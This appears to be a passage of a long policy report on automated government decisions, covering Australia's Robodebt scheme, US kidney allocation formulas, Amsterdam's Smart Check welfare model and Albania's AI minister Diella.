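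People who claim benefits for part of a year often have earnings that vary. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy who analysed the government's data for the Commission, pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging is particularly unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. He warned about averaging in 2017. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he thought at the time that the government could not possibly have done such a thing.

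If Mia's employer had given exact dates, the computer would have spread the $26,000 over the 13 fortnights she worked, and she would not have had a false debt. But the employment period on record was often the entire year. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those it had put through its online system.

### Who had to prove the facts

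Before Robodebt, the department reviewed about 20,000 mismatched files a year, choosing those most likely to involve a large overpayment. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not explain the mismatch, the officer required the employer to provide more specific payment information. Officers averaged a person's income only in limited circumstances, and often with the person's agreement.

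*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the overview of the Commission's report, describes how the department stopped checking with employers. Instead, it sent recipients a gross income figure and left them to disprove it, for periods going back as long as five years, although its website had told people to keep their payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients did not want a former boss to know they had been on benefits.

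Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so the department could expect to raise most of its debts against people who had not answered. Many of these people had probably moved house since they last claimed.

Answering the letter could be just as risky. Someone in Mia's position might truthfully confirm that she had earned $26,000 that year, without being warned that the computer would then spread the money over fortnights when she had no job. The debt notices did not explain the calculation either, so recipients could not see which figure to dispute.

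Nobody seems to have measured how often the compliance officers made mistakes, so Robodebt's error rate cannot be compared with theirs. Evidence for formulas from the studies that Meehl began gives Robodebt little support, because those studies compare experts and formulas that have the same facts. The compliance officers could get pay details that the computer did not have, and the department gave up this better evidence to save the cost of collecting it.

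### What officials knew

Government lawyers identified the legal flaw before the scheme began. In late 2014 the Department of Human Services raised the idea of averaging income with the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy. Lawyers there advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. Policy staff warned that the debts might be wrong.

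In February 2015 a briefing passed on the advice that the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, the minister for social services and later prime minister, was among those who read it. He had recently promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and he agreed that officials should develop the plan and work on the necessary changes. By early March, however, the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely claimed that the way officials assessed income would not change.

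Cabinet approved the plan as part of a budget package that the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years. The Commission pointed out that an honest proposal would have required Parliament to change retrospectively the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier. Such a proposal would certainly have met opposition, and the false statement allowed the government to avoid that debate.

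In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. By January 2017 there were many press stories about false debts, including one about a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, had already written to the responsible minister explaining that averaging was producing wrong figures. Outsiders had found the fault within about four months, much sooner than anyone found the one in the English speed cameras. But the government kept using averaging for almost three more years.

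The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry in 2017. The Department of Social Services gave him a new opinion from one of its lawyers, which supported averaging as a last resort but cited no statute or case. When he pressed for the earlier advice, senior officials falsely told him that the process had since changed to meet the lawyers' concerns. He reported in April that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. This was correct in the sense that the computer had followed its rules, as it did in calculating Mia's $5,525. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

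Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could overturn the department's decisions. Several of its members cancelled Robodebts because averaging alone could not prove that a debt existed. The department could have appealed against these rulings, but instead it looked for other evidence in the individual cases and continued averaging. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not use them in their own appeals.

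In 2018 another tribunal ruling, which relied on an article by the legal scholar Terry Carney, prompted the Department of Social Services to consult an outside law firm. The firm advised in a draft that August that averaging was not permissible. The department never had the advice finalised and did not act on it.

Two women then took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, Masterton, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. But the case led the department to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who concluded in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government settled the second case, Amato, and accepted a court declaration to the same effect. On 19 November it announced that it would stop raising debts based solely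 on averaged data.

The department knew of the fault but corrected it only for people who challenged their assessments. It could have corrected the fault for everyone at once, which is one of the advantages of a formula.

### Refunds and settlements

In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised the government that it was bound to lose part of a class action brought by recipients. The government then promised to refund the debts it had collected and cancel the rest. The Commission put the refunds at $746 million and the total the government wrote off at $1.751 billion. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) reports 794,000 false debts and 526,000 people affected. Both counts are higher than the Federal Court's, so the number of victims depends on which debts are included.

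The first settlement of the class action, in 2021, added $112 million, which the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes as interest and legal costs. The Royal Commission later made public thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen, and the lawyers used them to allege misfeasance in public office. Misfeasance requires that an official acted beyond their powers, knew the act was unlawful or did not care whether it was, and knew of or disregarded the likely harm.

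In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more, including $475 million in compensation. Rowland's *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* describes this as potentially the largest class action settlement in Australian history. Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. Because the parties settled, no court has decided whether officials committed misfeasance, though Beach thought the case was stronger for the years after the scheme's problems became known in 2017.

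About 125,000 people had registered claims, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. Most people who repaid a false debt can take a fixed sum of $1,750 without evidence of harm. They can also ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who developed such an illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed materially to the death. Services Australia expects individual payments to start in mid-2028, nearly twelve years after the first mass mailings, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*.

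The scheme fell far short of its promised savings. The Commission estimated that it had cost the government a net $565 million, according to *Robodebt*, a page by the Australian Greens, who opposed the scheme. The second settlement could bring the loss to about $1.1 billion.

### Findings against officials

The Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its conclusions in March 2026. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concludes that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services who were preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigators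 referred neither for prosecution, because key admissions they had made during the inquiry were inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak.

The other four, including Morrison, did not engage in corrupt conduct. The Royal Commission had found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he knew of the legal warning and did not ask why it had disappeared from the proposal. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, maintains that the new report clears him of this too. But a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt, so the absence of corruption does not by itself excuse Morrison.

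The public would have struggled to find Woodrow Wilson's single responsible official in Robodebt. One department ran the computer and another was responsible for the law. Each could cite the other's assurances, and the minister could cite assurances from both.

### Automation or administration

Many Australian commentators put most of the blame for Robodebt on people. Carney cites the social policy scholar Paul Henman, who argues that it was not a "techno-failure". Nataliya Ilyushina, an economist quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, likens the scheme to giving a task to an underqualified employee and blames the people who misjudged what the machine could do.

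The best evidence for this view is the manual version the department ran in 2015, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data to raise a debt if a recipient did not respond. A clerk with a calculator would have sent Mia the same false bill. People, not computers, also wrote the misleading Cabinet proposal and deceived the Ombudsman.

The software also sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted the same earnings twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. Fixing these faults would not have helped Mia, because the averaging rule was working as intended.

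Automating a bad rule produced hundreds of thousands of bad decisions and removed the conversations in which somebody might have noticed the errors. The plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments over three financial years. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed 43 years to review them. Averaging appealed to the department because it allowed a computer to finish a case without staff having to phone employers. An officer who had to contact Mia would probably have heard that she had lost her job halfway through the year.

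The same lawyer quoted by IDM summed up the Commission's message on automation as "There should have been a human in the loop". The manual version suggests that this would not have been enough, because its staff were in the loop and followed the rule they had been given. Mia needed an official who could obtain her pay records and was free to conclude that she owed nothing. A computer could also do the sums correctly, and more consistently than an officer, if employers supplied pay figures for each fortnight.

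*The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) recommends a strong culture of ethics and systems for accountability in institutions that automate decisions. Robodebt was already subject to accountability systems, but officials got around them one by one. More specific rules might be harder to evade. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that any proposal put to Cabinet include the legal advice on whether it needs a change in the law, which would have made the 2015 proposal much harder to write. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish its important social security decisions.

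### The aged-care tool

In November 2025 the federal government made a different kind of automated assessment mandatory. The Integrated Assessment Tool helps determine how much funding an older person gets for care. A human assessor collects the information, and the tool uses it to assign a funding level. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, published in July 2026, reported that assessors could not override the result. The tool assigned a lower level of support to many people who had asked for a reassessment because their health had got worse.

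When a person has become sicker but is assessed at a lower level than before, the result looks like an error, though the earlier assessment could have used a more generous scale. A Senate inquiry heard that the health department had received 834 requests for internal review since November. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many assessments the tool had made and how many requests succeeded. The number may understate the problem, since people frail enough to need care are poorly placed to contest a decision. The Ombudsman confirmed in April 2026 that his office was investigating complaints about the tool.

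Senators from several parties and an independent, David Pocock, then got a bill through the upper house. It would require the tool to "support, not replace" assessors' professional judgement, and so let them override the tool. As of July 2026, the lower house had not passed the bill.

The poor record of judges who overrode bail algorithms is weak evidence against the senators, because researchers could check those judges' decisions against what defendants later did, whereas no later event shows how much help an 85-year-old should have received. Somebody decided how much weight to give difficulty with bathing relative to difficulty with memory, and where one level of funding ends and the next begins. These are largely choices about how to share public money, and a formula's record at prediction does not make them correct.

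An advantage of the tool is that two people with the same recorded needs get the same funding wherever they live. Unrestricted overrides could undo that, especially if sympathetic assessors moved most of their clients up a level. A reasonable compromise would be to let assessors depart from the tool if they give a written reason. European law would require some power of override for high-risk systems. The department could then count how often assessors gave each reason, and a common one would indicate either a gap in the tool or a bad habit among its staff.

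### "Evaluative determinations"

A 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for help such as personal care and equipment, goes in the opposite direction. According to iTnews, the bill would allow computer systems to make "evaluative determinations", which its explanatory memorandum defines to include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind.

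Deciding how much help a disabled person needs usually takes judgement, unlike adding up payments. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objects that the bill would let the minister automate decisions that the law has ordinarily left to human judgement. He also thinks it would make automated decisions harder to review, and he wants much better safeguards against incorrect or unlawful ones.

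The definition matters because Robodebt ended with the court declaring, in Amato, that averaged income could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. If the law treats a computer's output as a state of mind, an agency could argue that the satisfaction requirement is met whenever the program produces a result. Judges might well reject that argument and still ask whether the evidence could support the conclusion. But a claimant would have to reach a court to find out, and the Robodebt litigation suggests that few do.

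### The promised framework

In 2023 the Royal Commission urged the government to consider a single legal framework for automated government services. It said that people affected should have a clear way to seek a review, departments should explain in plain language how their systems work, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. It also suggested a body with the power to audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted the Commission's recommendations, at least in principle, but iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported at the time that it had promised only to consider the legal framework and the audit body.

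*Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026) says the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing the framework in July 2026, three years after the Commission reported. By then, the aged-care tool was mandatory and the disability bill was before parliament. Western Australia has moved faster. The state government's *Privacy and accountability in automated decision making* sets out requirements for its public sector from 1 July 2026.

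Federal agencies have not been open about what they automate. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies that have legal authority to use automated decision-making. Only four disclosed that they used it, and none published guidelines or policies on its use. Nine others mentioned the subject without confirming whether they used automated decision-making.

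Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Automated decision-making* explains that from 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including most federal agencies, must describe their use of automated decisions in their privacy policies. This will help people find out that a computer was involved, but a general description might not have told Mia that the department had divided her year's pay by 26. Publishing the rules themselves, as the Commission recommended, would have let an expert such as Whiteford work through her case before the first letter went out.

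Carney thinks the reforms since 2023 have restored adequate ways for individuals to get wrong decisions corrected, but have done too little to prevent large-scale harm. He compares Australia's experience with similar failures abroad, including the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and argues for new regulators that would examine automated programmes before and after their release. Such a regulator would need the power to stop a programme. The tribunal members who cancelled Robodebts understood the fault, but they could rule only on the case in front of them.

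## Kidney allocation in the United States and welfare checks in Amsterdam

The proposal that Australia's Cabinet approved for Robodebt did not mention income averaging, so the public had no chance to object to it in advance. Two other public bodies did consult the people their formulas would affect. The American transplant network argued for about ten years with patients, surgeons and statisticians over who should get a donated kidney, and changed the purpose of its formula as a result. The city of Amsterdam asked benefit recipients about a model for spotting faulty welfare applications. It made some of the changes they wanted, but went ahead with the model even though they asked it to stop.

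### The proposal to maximise life-years

About 94,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney, according to Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026). When somebody dies and leaves a usable kidney, a computer ranks the compatible patients, and hospitals are supposed to get the offer in that order. Before December 2014, the ranking depended mainly on how long each patient had waited. That was easy to understand, but it took little account of how long the kidney would last or the patient would live. According to Stanford HAI, this was wasteful because a young donor's kidney could go to an old patient with few years left, while an elderly donor's kidney could go to a young patient who would later need another.

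David Robinson tells the story of the replacement in his book *Voices in the Code* (2022). The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the nonprofit that ran the system, began to rewrite the formula in 2003. In February 2007, as Robinson recounted to Tech Policy Press, hundreds of people met for a day to discuss a proposal called LYFT, or life years from transplant. They included surgeons, nurses and data scientists, but also transplant recipients and living donors. The proposal ranked patients by a subtraction:

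life-years gained = expected years of life with the transplant − expected years without it.

To get the most life from scarce kidneys, the life years from transplant (LYFT) proposal would have favoured the patients expected to gain the most years. Older patients usually gain fewer years, so many of them would have fallen behind younger people who had waited less time. Waiting would also have hurt them, because patients have fewer years to gain as they grow older on the list. Supporters of LYFT could answer that a 35-year-old who dies on dialysis loses far more life than a 65-year-old does. Statistics can't settle this disagreement because it is about what a fair share of life is. According to *A Kidney Transplant Support System for Patient-Clinician Shared Decision-Making*, patients tend to favour waiting time, medical urgency and quality of life, which can conflict with getting the greatest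 total benefit.

Simulations at least let both sides argue about the same facts. Statisticians ran donor and patient records through each draft of the formula, then published estimates of who would gain and lose. Stanford HAI notes that the formula's logic and detailed data on its operation are public, so outsiders could check the claims. Participants did not need to understand the survival model to see that a draft would move kidneys from people over 50 to people under 50.

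The network's second proposal, in 2011, was to offer most kidneys first to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. Federal officials warned that this might break the law against age discrimination, and the network dropped it. The network released a third plan for public comment in 2012. Its board adopted the plan the next year, and it took effect on 4 December 2014.

### How the compromise works

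The 2014 rule applies the life-years idea to only about a fifth of the kidneys.

1. The computer gives each kidney a quality score from 0 to 100, where a low number means that it should last longer. The original score used ten facts about the donor, such as age, weight, blood pressure and cause of death.
2. It gives each adult patient a score for expected survival after a transplant, based on age, years on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier organ transplant. A low number again means longer survival.
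3. Kidneys in the best fifth go first to patients in the best fifth, after some special groups such as people whose immune systems reject most kidneys.
4. For other kidneys, adults compete mainly on waiting time. Time on dialysis counts even if the patient joined the list years after starting it.

For a patient over 25 who is on dialysis and has never had a transplant, the survival score before conversion to a percentile is

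without diabetes: 0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1)

with diabetes: 1.262 + 0.032 × (age − 25) + 0.216 × ln(years on dialysis + 1).

Take two hypothetical patients at the same hospital, with the same blood group and no special priority. The life-years in the table are invented.

| | Rosa | Walter |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 35 | 62 |
| Diabetes | no | yes |
| Years on dialysis | 2 | 6 |
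| Years on the waiting list | 2 | 3 |
| Life-years gained from a transplant | 12 | 4 |
| Survival score | 0.82 | 2.87 |

Rosa's score puts her well within the best fifth, and Walter's puts him far outside it. Which of them comes first depends on the rule.

| Rule | Kidney in the best fifth | Any other kidney both would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Old (time on the list) | Walter | Walter |
| Proposed (life-years gained) | Rosa | Rosa |
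| Adopted in 2014 | Rosa | Walter |

The credit for time on dialysis matters most to patients whose doctors refer them late. If Walter had joined the list only a year ago, the old rule would have put him behind Rosa, but the new one would still count all six of his years on dialysis.

Older patients did not get everything they wanted. Even without diabetes, Walter would score 2.35, well outside the best fifth, so his age alone nearly rules him out of priority for the best kidneys. Patients just either side of the cut-off may have almost the same prospects, and the scores are not precise enough to justify treating them very differently. Given two kidneys, the quality score identifies the one that will last longer only about 60 per cent of the time. Using the survival score for only a fifth of the kidneys at least limits the harm such errors can do.

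### What happened after 2014

In a 2016 article in the *Journal of the American Society of Nephrology*, Allan Massie and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University compared the first nine months of the new rule with the two years before it. They found that the share of recipients more than 30 years older than their donors fell from 19.4 to 15 per cent, while the share whose immune systems react to virtually every donor rose from 1 to 10.3 per cent. Transplant rates rose for Black and Hispanic patients and for patients under 40, and fell somewhat for people over 50. The overall rate did not change, because the rule does not increase the supply of kidneys.

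The early gains later shrank because some of them came from a backlog of people who had waited for years. Under the new rule, more kidneys also travelled long distances, and the share that were slow to start working rose from 24.8 to 29.9 per cent. Simulations had forecast about 8,380 extra years of life from each year's transplants, but nobody can observe how long the same patients would have lived under the old rule.

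A serious error also remained in one of the formula's inputs after the long debate. Patients who are not yet on dialysis can start earning waiting time when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. For years, laboratories used equations that raised the estimate for Black patients, in one common version by about 16 per cent. A Black patient whose result would otherwise have been 18 got 18 × 1.16 = 20.9, and had to become sicker before earning any waiting time. The network banned such equations for this purpose in 2022, and the next year it required hospitals to restore the lost time.

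HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports that 21,119 patients had received such corrections by June 2025, with a median gain of 1.7 years. Transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, then gradually declined, while other candidates saw no significant initial change. The correction came too late for anyone who had already died waiting. The allocation formula had counted waiting time as its designers intended, so checking the formula alone would not have revealed the fault.

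The quality score also counted race. Until October 2024, a kidney from a Black donor got a worse score than an otherwise identical kidney from a donor who was not Black. The network's Minority Affairs Committee started the effort to remove race from the score. He, Thomas and Reed (2026), in *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile*, found that after the change Black donors supplied 16.9 per cent of the kidneys in the best category, up from 6.9 per cent. Hospitals used a larger share of Black donors' kidneys overall, but a smaller share within most quality categories. Perhaps surgeons still judged these kidneys as they had before the formula changed.

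### Skipping the list

Patients and surgeons had spent ten years negotiating the order of the list, but that order protects patients only if people follow it. Local nonprofits called organ procurement organisations recover organs and offer them to hospitals. When they fear a kidney will go to waste, they sometimes abandon the ranking and offer the kidney to a hospital they expect to accept it. That hospital can then choose any of its patients. *AOOS Workgroup Update* (Wilkerson, 2025) puts the share of all organs allocated out of sequence at about 1 per cent in 2019 and 18 per cent in 2024.

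A New York Times investigation, republished by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Organ transplant system ‘in chaos’ as waiting lists are ignored* (2025), describes Marcus Edsall-Parr, a 15-year-old who had waited nearly a decade for a kidney. He was first in line for one that was a perfect match, but it went to a middle-aged man 3,557 places below him. The Times counted more than 1,200 people over five years who died after getting near the top of a waiting list for an organ and being skipped. Their doctors might have turned the organ down, but they never had the chance to consider it.

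There is a reasonable case for skipping. A kidney deteriorates while hospitals consider it, and about 30 per cent of the kidneys recovered in the year to October 2024 never reached a patient, according to He and colleagues. Giving a kidney to the 500th person on the list is better than throwing it away. In *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026) tested whether kidneys placed out of order would otherwise have been thrown away. They studied 4,313 donors whose two kidneys had the same quality score, but who had one placed by following the list and the other out of order.

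| Recipients of the paired kidneys | In order | Out of order |
|---|---|---|
| Median place on the list | 9 | 462 |
| Median years on dialysis (if any) | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| Women | 43.1% | 33.9% |
| Privately insured | 23.0% | 29.1% |

Skipping the list therefore favoured people who had spent less time on dialysis, the opposite of what the 2014 compromise was meant to do. Recipient survival and kidney survival did not differ significantly between the two groups. The second kidney had typically spent about five hours longer on ice, and some second kidneys may have had damage that the score does not measure, so part of the skipping may have been necessary. But organisations were also departing from the list much sooner. Across all kidneys allocated out of order, the median place at which organisations first left the list fell from 466 in 2020 to 29 in 2024. By then such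 kidneys made up 22.6 per cent of transplants from deceased donors.

Government policy helped cause this. Regulators had begun to judge procurement organisations partly by how many of their organs were transplanted, which gave the organisations a reason to offer an organ to whoever would accept it quickly rather than to the next patient on the list. The formula's designers had decided who should come first, but they did not control the incentives of the people applying it.

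### The federal response

On 21 February 2025, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which oversees the transplant network, told the network that procurement organisations had no authority to depart from the list to avoid wasting organs (HRSA, 2025). Only a hospital that had already received an organ could redirect it, and only if the intended patient could not use it. Offers had to go to individual patients, not to hospitals. HRSA also complained that staff appeared to be making some offers by text message and personal phone, which nobody could audit. It asked for a public tool showing how often patients lost access to organs because of departures from the list.

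A public dashboard followed in August and showed that 15.2 per cent of all organs were allocated out of sequence that June, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. HRSA's *A Year in Review* explains that HRSA also made the network pause work on related new allocation formulas until it had fixed the problem. For kidneys, He and colleagues found that the share fell from 20.2 per cent in the year to October 2024 to 16.8 per cent in the following year. They caution that the fall is hard to attribute to either the new quality score or the federal measures, because the two overlapped. The share did not fall among the poorest-quality kidneys, where the argument about waste is strongest.

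A ban alone could leave more kidneys unused. In January 2026 the network's board discussed a standard fast route for kidneys that are hard to place (OPTN, 2026). Several hospitals would consider an offer at once to save time, but the final choice would still follow the list. By February the working group had sent draft proposals to HRSA and was reviewing the agency's comments. Procurement organisations remain under pressure, because a federal rule of 3 November 2026 keeps the performance-based system and should open 35 service areas to competition, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes Its 2026 Organ Procurement Organization Rule* (2026).

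### Amsterdam after the childcare scandal

Dutch officials had good reason to be careful with welfare algorithms. In 2019 it emerged that the national government had used one to pick out possible fraud in childcare benefits. Over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many fell into debt trying to repay money they had been entitled to, and in 2021 the government resigned.

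Amsterdam began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019 and tried to avoid those mistakes. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reports that caseworkers were already choosing which welfare applications to send to investigators. The investigators could demand bank records or turn up at an applicant's home, but more than half of their investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped a model would flag fewer people and find more real errors. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

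The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier claims, but not gender, nationality or age. The designers chose a type of model that shows how each fact contributes to the score. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who decided what to do.

The city also had to define fairness. It chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, so that no group would face a disproportionate number of needless investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the first version of the model.

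| First model | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those who had done nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against foreigners by the city's measure, in the second row, but against Dutch citizens by the measure in the last row, since a flag on a Dutch citizen was more likely to be a mistake. ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about bail scores because of the same conflict between measures. Amsterdam at least chose its measure openly and gave a reason.

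### The Participation Council says no

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, did not. The council first heard about Smart Check in the autumn of 2021. After two more meetings, its criticism led the city to use fewer facts about applicants and to leave out some that could cause bias, including age.

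The council, whose members knew what an investigation was like for honest applicants, still wanted the city to stop. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The low fraud rate supports this objection, because even a good model can flag more honest people than cheats. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 applicants are committing fraud, and that the model catches 21 of them but wrongly flags a tenth of the honest ones. It would then flag 97 honest people along with the 21 cheats. The city's own ratio might have been better, since it was looking for serious mistakes as well as fraud, and caseworkers faced the same problem.

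Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because its members felt so strongly about the benefits system. Even if he was right, that is no reason to discount their answer, because people who have been investigated have relevant experience, and a consultation that can only end in approval has little value.

Amsterdam's elected council had even less influence. Its members learned of Smart Check in March 2023, the month the city had planned to launch the pilot, and nobody asked them to vote on it. Ben Green has proposed that the public or its representatives approve an algorithm before an agency uses it. Had the city followed that proposal, the council members would have had to decide whether they wanted such a system at all.

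### Fair in the test, unfair in the pilot

The city tested the first model on about a year of recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few agencies do, and found the opposite pattern. The caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than foreigners, and women more often than men.

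To fix the model, the data scientists changed the weight of past cases in its training data. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose files had contained real problems, and more to those whose files had not. They did the reverse for Western applicants. The difference between the two nationality groups almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, because the data scientists had not adjusted the weights to correct for it.

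In a pilot that Lighthouse Reports dates to June to August 2023, the model then scored nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved an investigation. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than foreigners, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

The model probably flagged too many people because of its training data. More than half of the cases in that data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city could have raised the threshold to compensate. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though chance may have played a part because the numbers were small. If the 1,600 applicants included equal numbers of men and women, and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of the men, a 22 per cent gap would mean that it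 wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

De Koning's team wanted about another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

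The decision sent applicants back to caseworkers whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found this hard to accept, and he has a point. A promised report on human bias in the welfare process has been delayed several times. Still, the pilot had given the city no evidence that the model was better. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, suggested the money could have paid for more staff to talk to people. Stopping an unsuccessful trial after a few months was also far better than what Australia did with Robodebt.

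### What the participants could change

Kidney patients could change the aim of the formula. The network first wanted to get as many years of life as possible from the available kidneys, but ended up giving that aim priority for a fifth of them. In Amsterdam, welfare recipients could change the list of inputs, but the city had already decided to predict which applicants needed investigating. The city stopped 20 months after the Participation Council asked it to, and only when its own figures turned out badly.

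A difference between the two problems partly explains this. There are too few kidneys, so somebody has to rank the patients, and even LYFT's fiercest opponents needed some rule. Nobody needed Smart Check in the same way. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Benefit recipients might have helped to design an algorithm with that aim.

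The kidney participants also had more power. Surgeons and hospitals have to carry out the policy, so the network could hardly ignore them. But organised groups can use this influence to protect their own interests while others are absent. A patient whose doctor never refers her for a transplant doesn't appear in the ranking, and is unlikely to attend a meeting about it. The Participation Council's 15 members, by contrast, spoke for about 35,000 welfare recipients but could only advise. Small concessions may not win recipients over. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which even a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI, and left their basic objection unchanged.

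Consultation also takes time. If the simulations were right about the 8,380 life-years, adopting the kidney rule three years sooner would have added about 25,000 years of life. But the first draft would have treated older patients much worse, and a lawsuit might have forced the network to withdraw it. Some of the delay helped produce a rule that people could accept, though it is hard to believe that all ten years were necessary.

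Regulators now sometimes make urgent changes before consulting the public. OPTN (2026) records that the network's board approved a change to lung allocation by emergency action, with public comment to follow within six months. In a letter that February, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) objected that officials appeared to have overridden the lung committee's unanimous recommendations, and asked how they had used the expert advice. The committees also need staff. UNOS's contract ended in December 2025, and HRSA's *June 2026 update* (2026) shows that the agency was still looking for a contractor to support the committees six months later.

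## Albania's AI minister for public contracts

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the rank of minister and the job of ridding public contracts of corruption, long before his officials had written down how it would do that. Unlike the kidney patients and Amsterdam's benefit recipients, Albanians had no draft to argue about.

Governments buy most things, from roads to software, by tender. An office describes what it wants, firms submit bids, and officials choose a winner. Somebody can take a bribe at each step. In its yearly reports on Albania, which hopes to join the EU by 2030, the European Commission repeatedly raises corruption in public contracts.

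### A nation of cousins

Albania has about 2.3 million people, and Rama likes to call it a nation of cousins. He means that officials can hardly deal fairly and openly with bidders in a country where everyone has connections. He argued, in remarks reported by the Romanian broadcaster Digi24, that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and fears no reprisals, and he promised tenders completely free of corruption.

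The government played parliament a recorded speech in which Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional Albanian dress, made the same case about having no relatives to favour. Opposition members banged on their desks and shouted until the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

Rama also said that Diella would process data and give quick answers, not govern or make final decisions. This limit is sensible, but it undercuts the promise, because an official who makes the final choice can still favour a relative. Diella's recommendation would restrain him only if he had to explain publicly why he had departed from it. The government says that the process will be open to audit, which might force him to do so, but it has not explained in any detail how Diella would oversee a tender.

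### What Diella did in its first year

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The National Agency for the Information Society, known as AKSHI, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Within a few months it had handled nearly a million interactions and issued more than 36,000 documents, according to ARY News' *The woman fighting to reclaim her face from Albania's 'AI minister'*.

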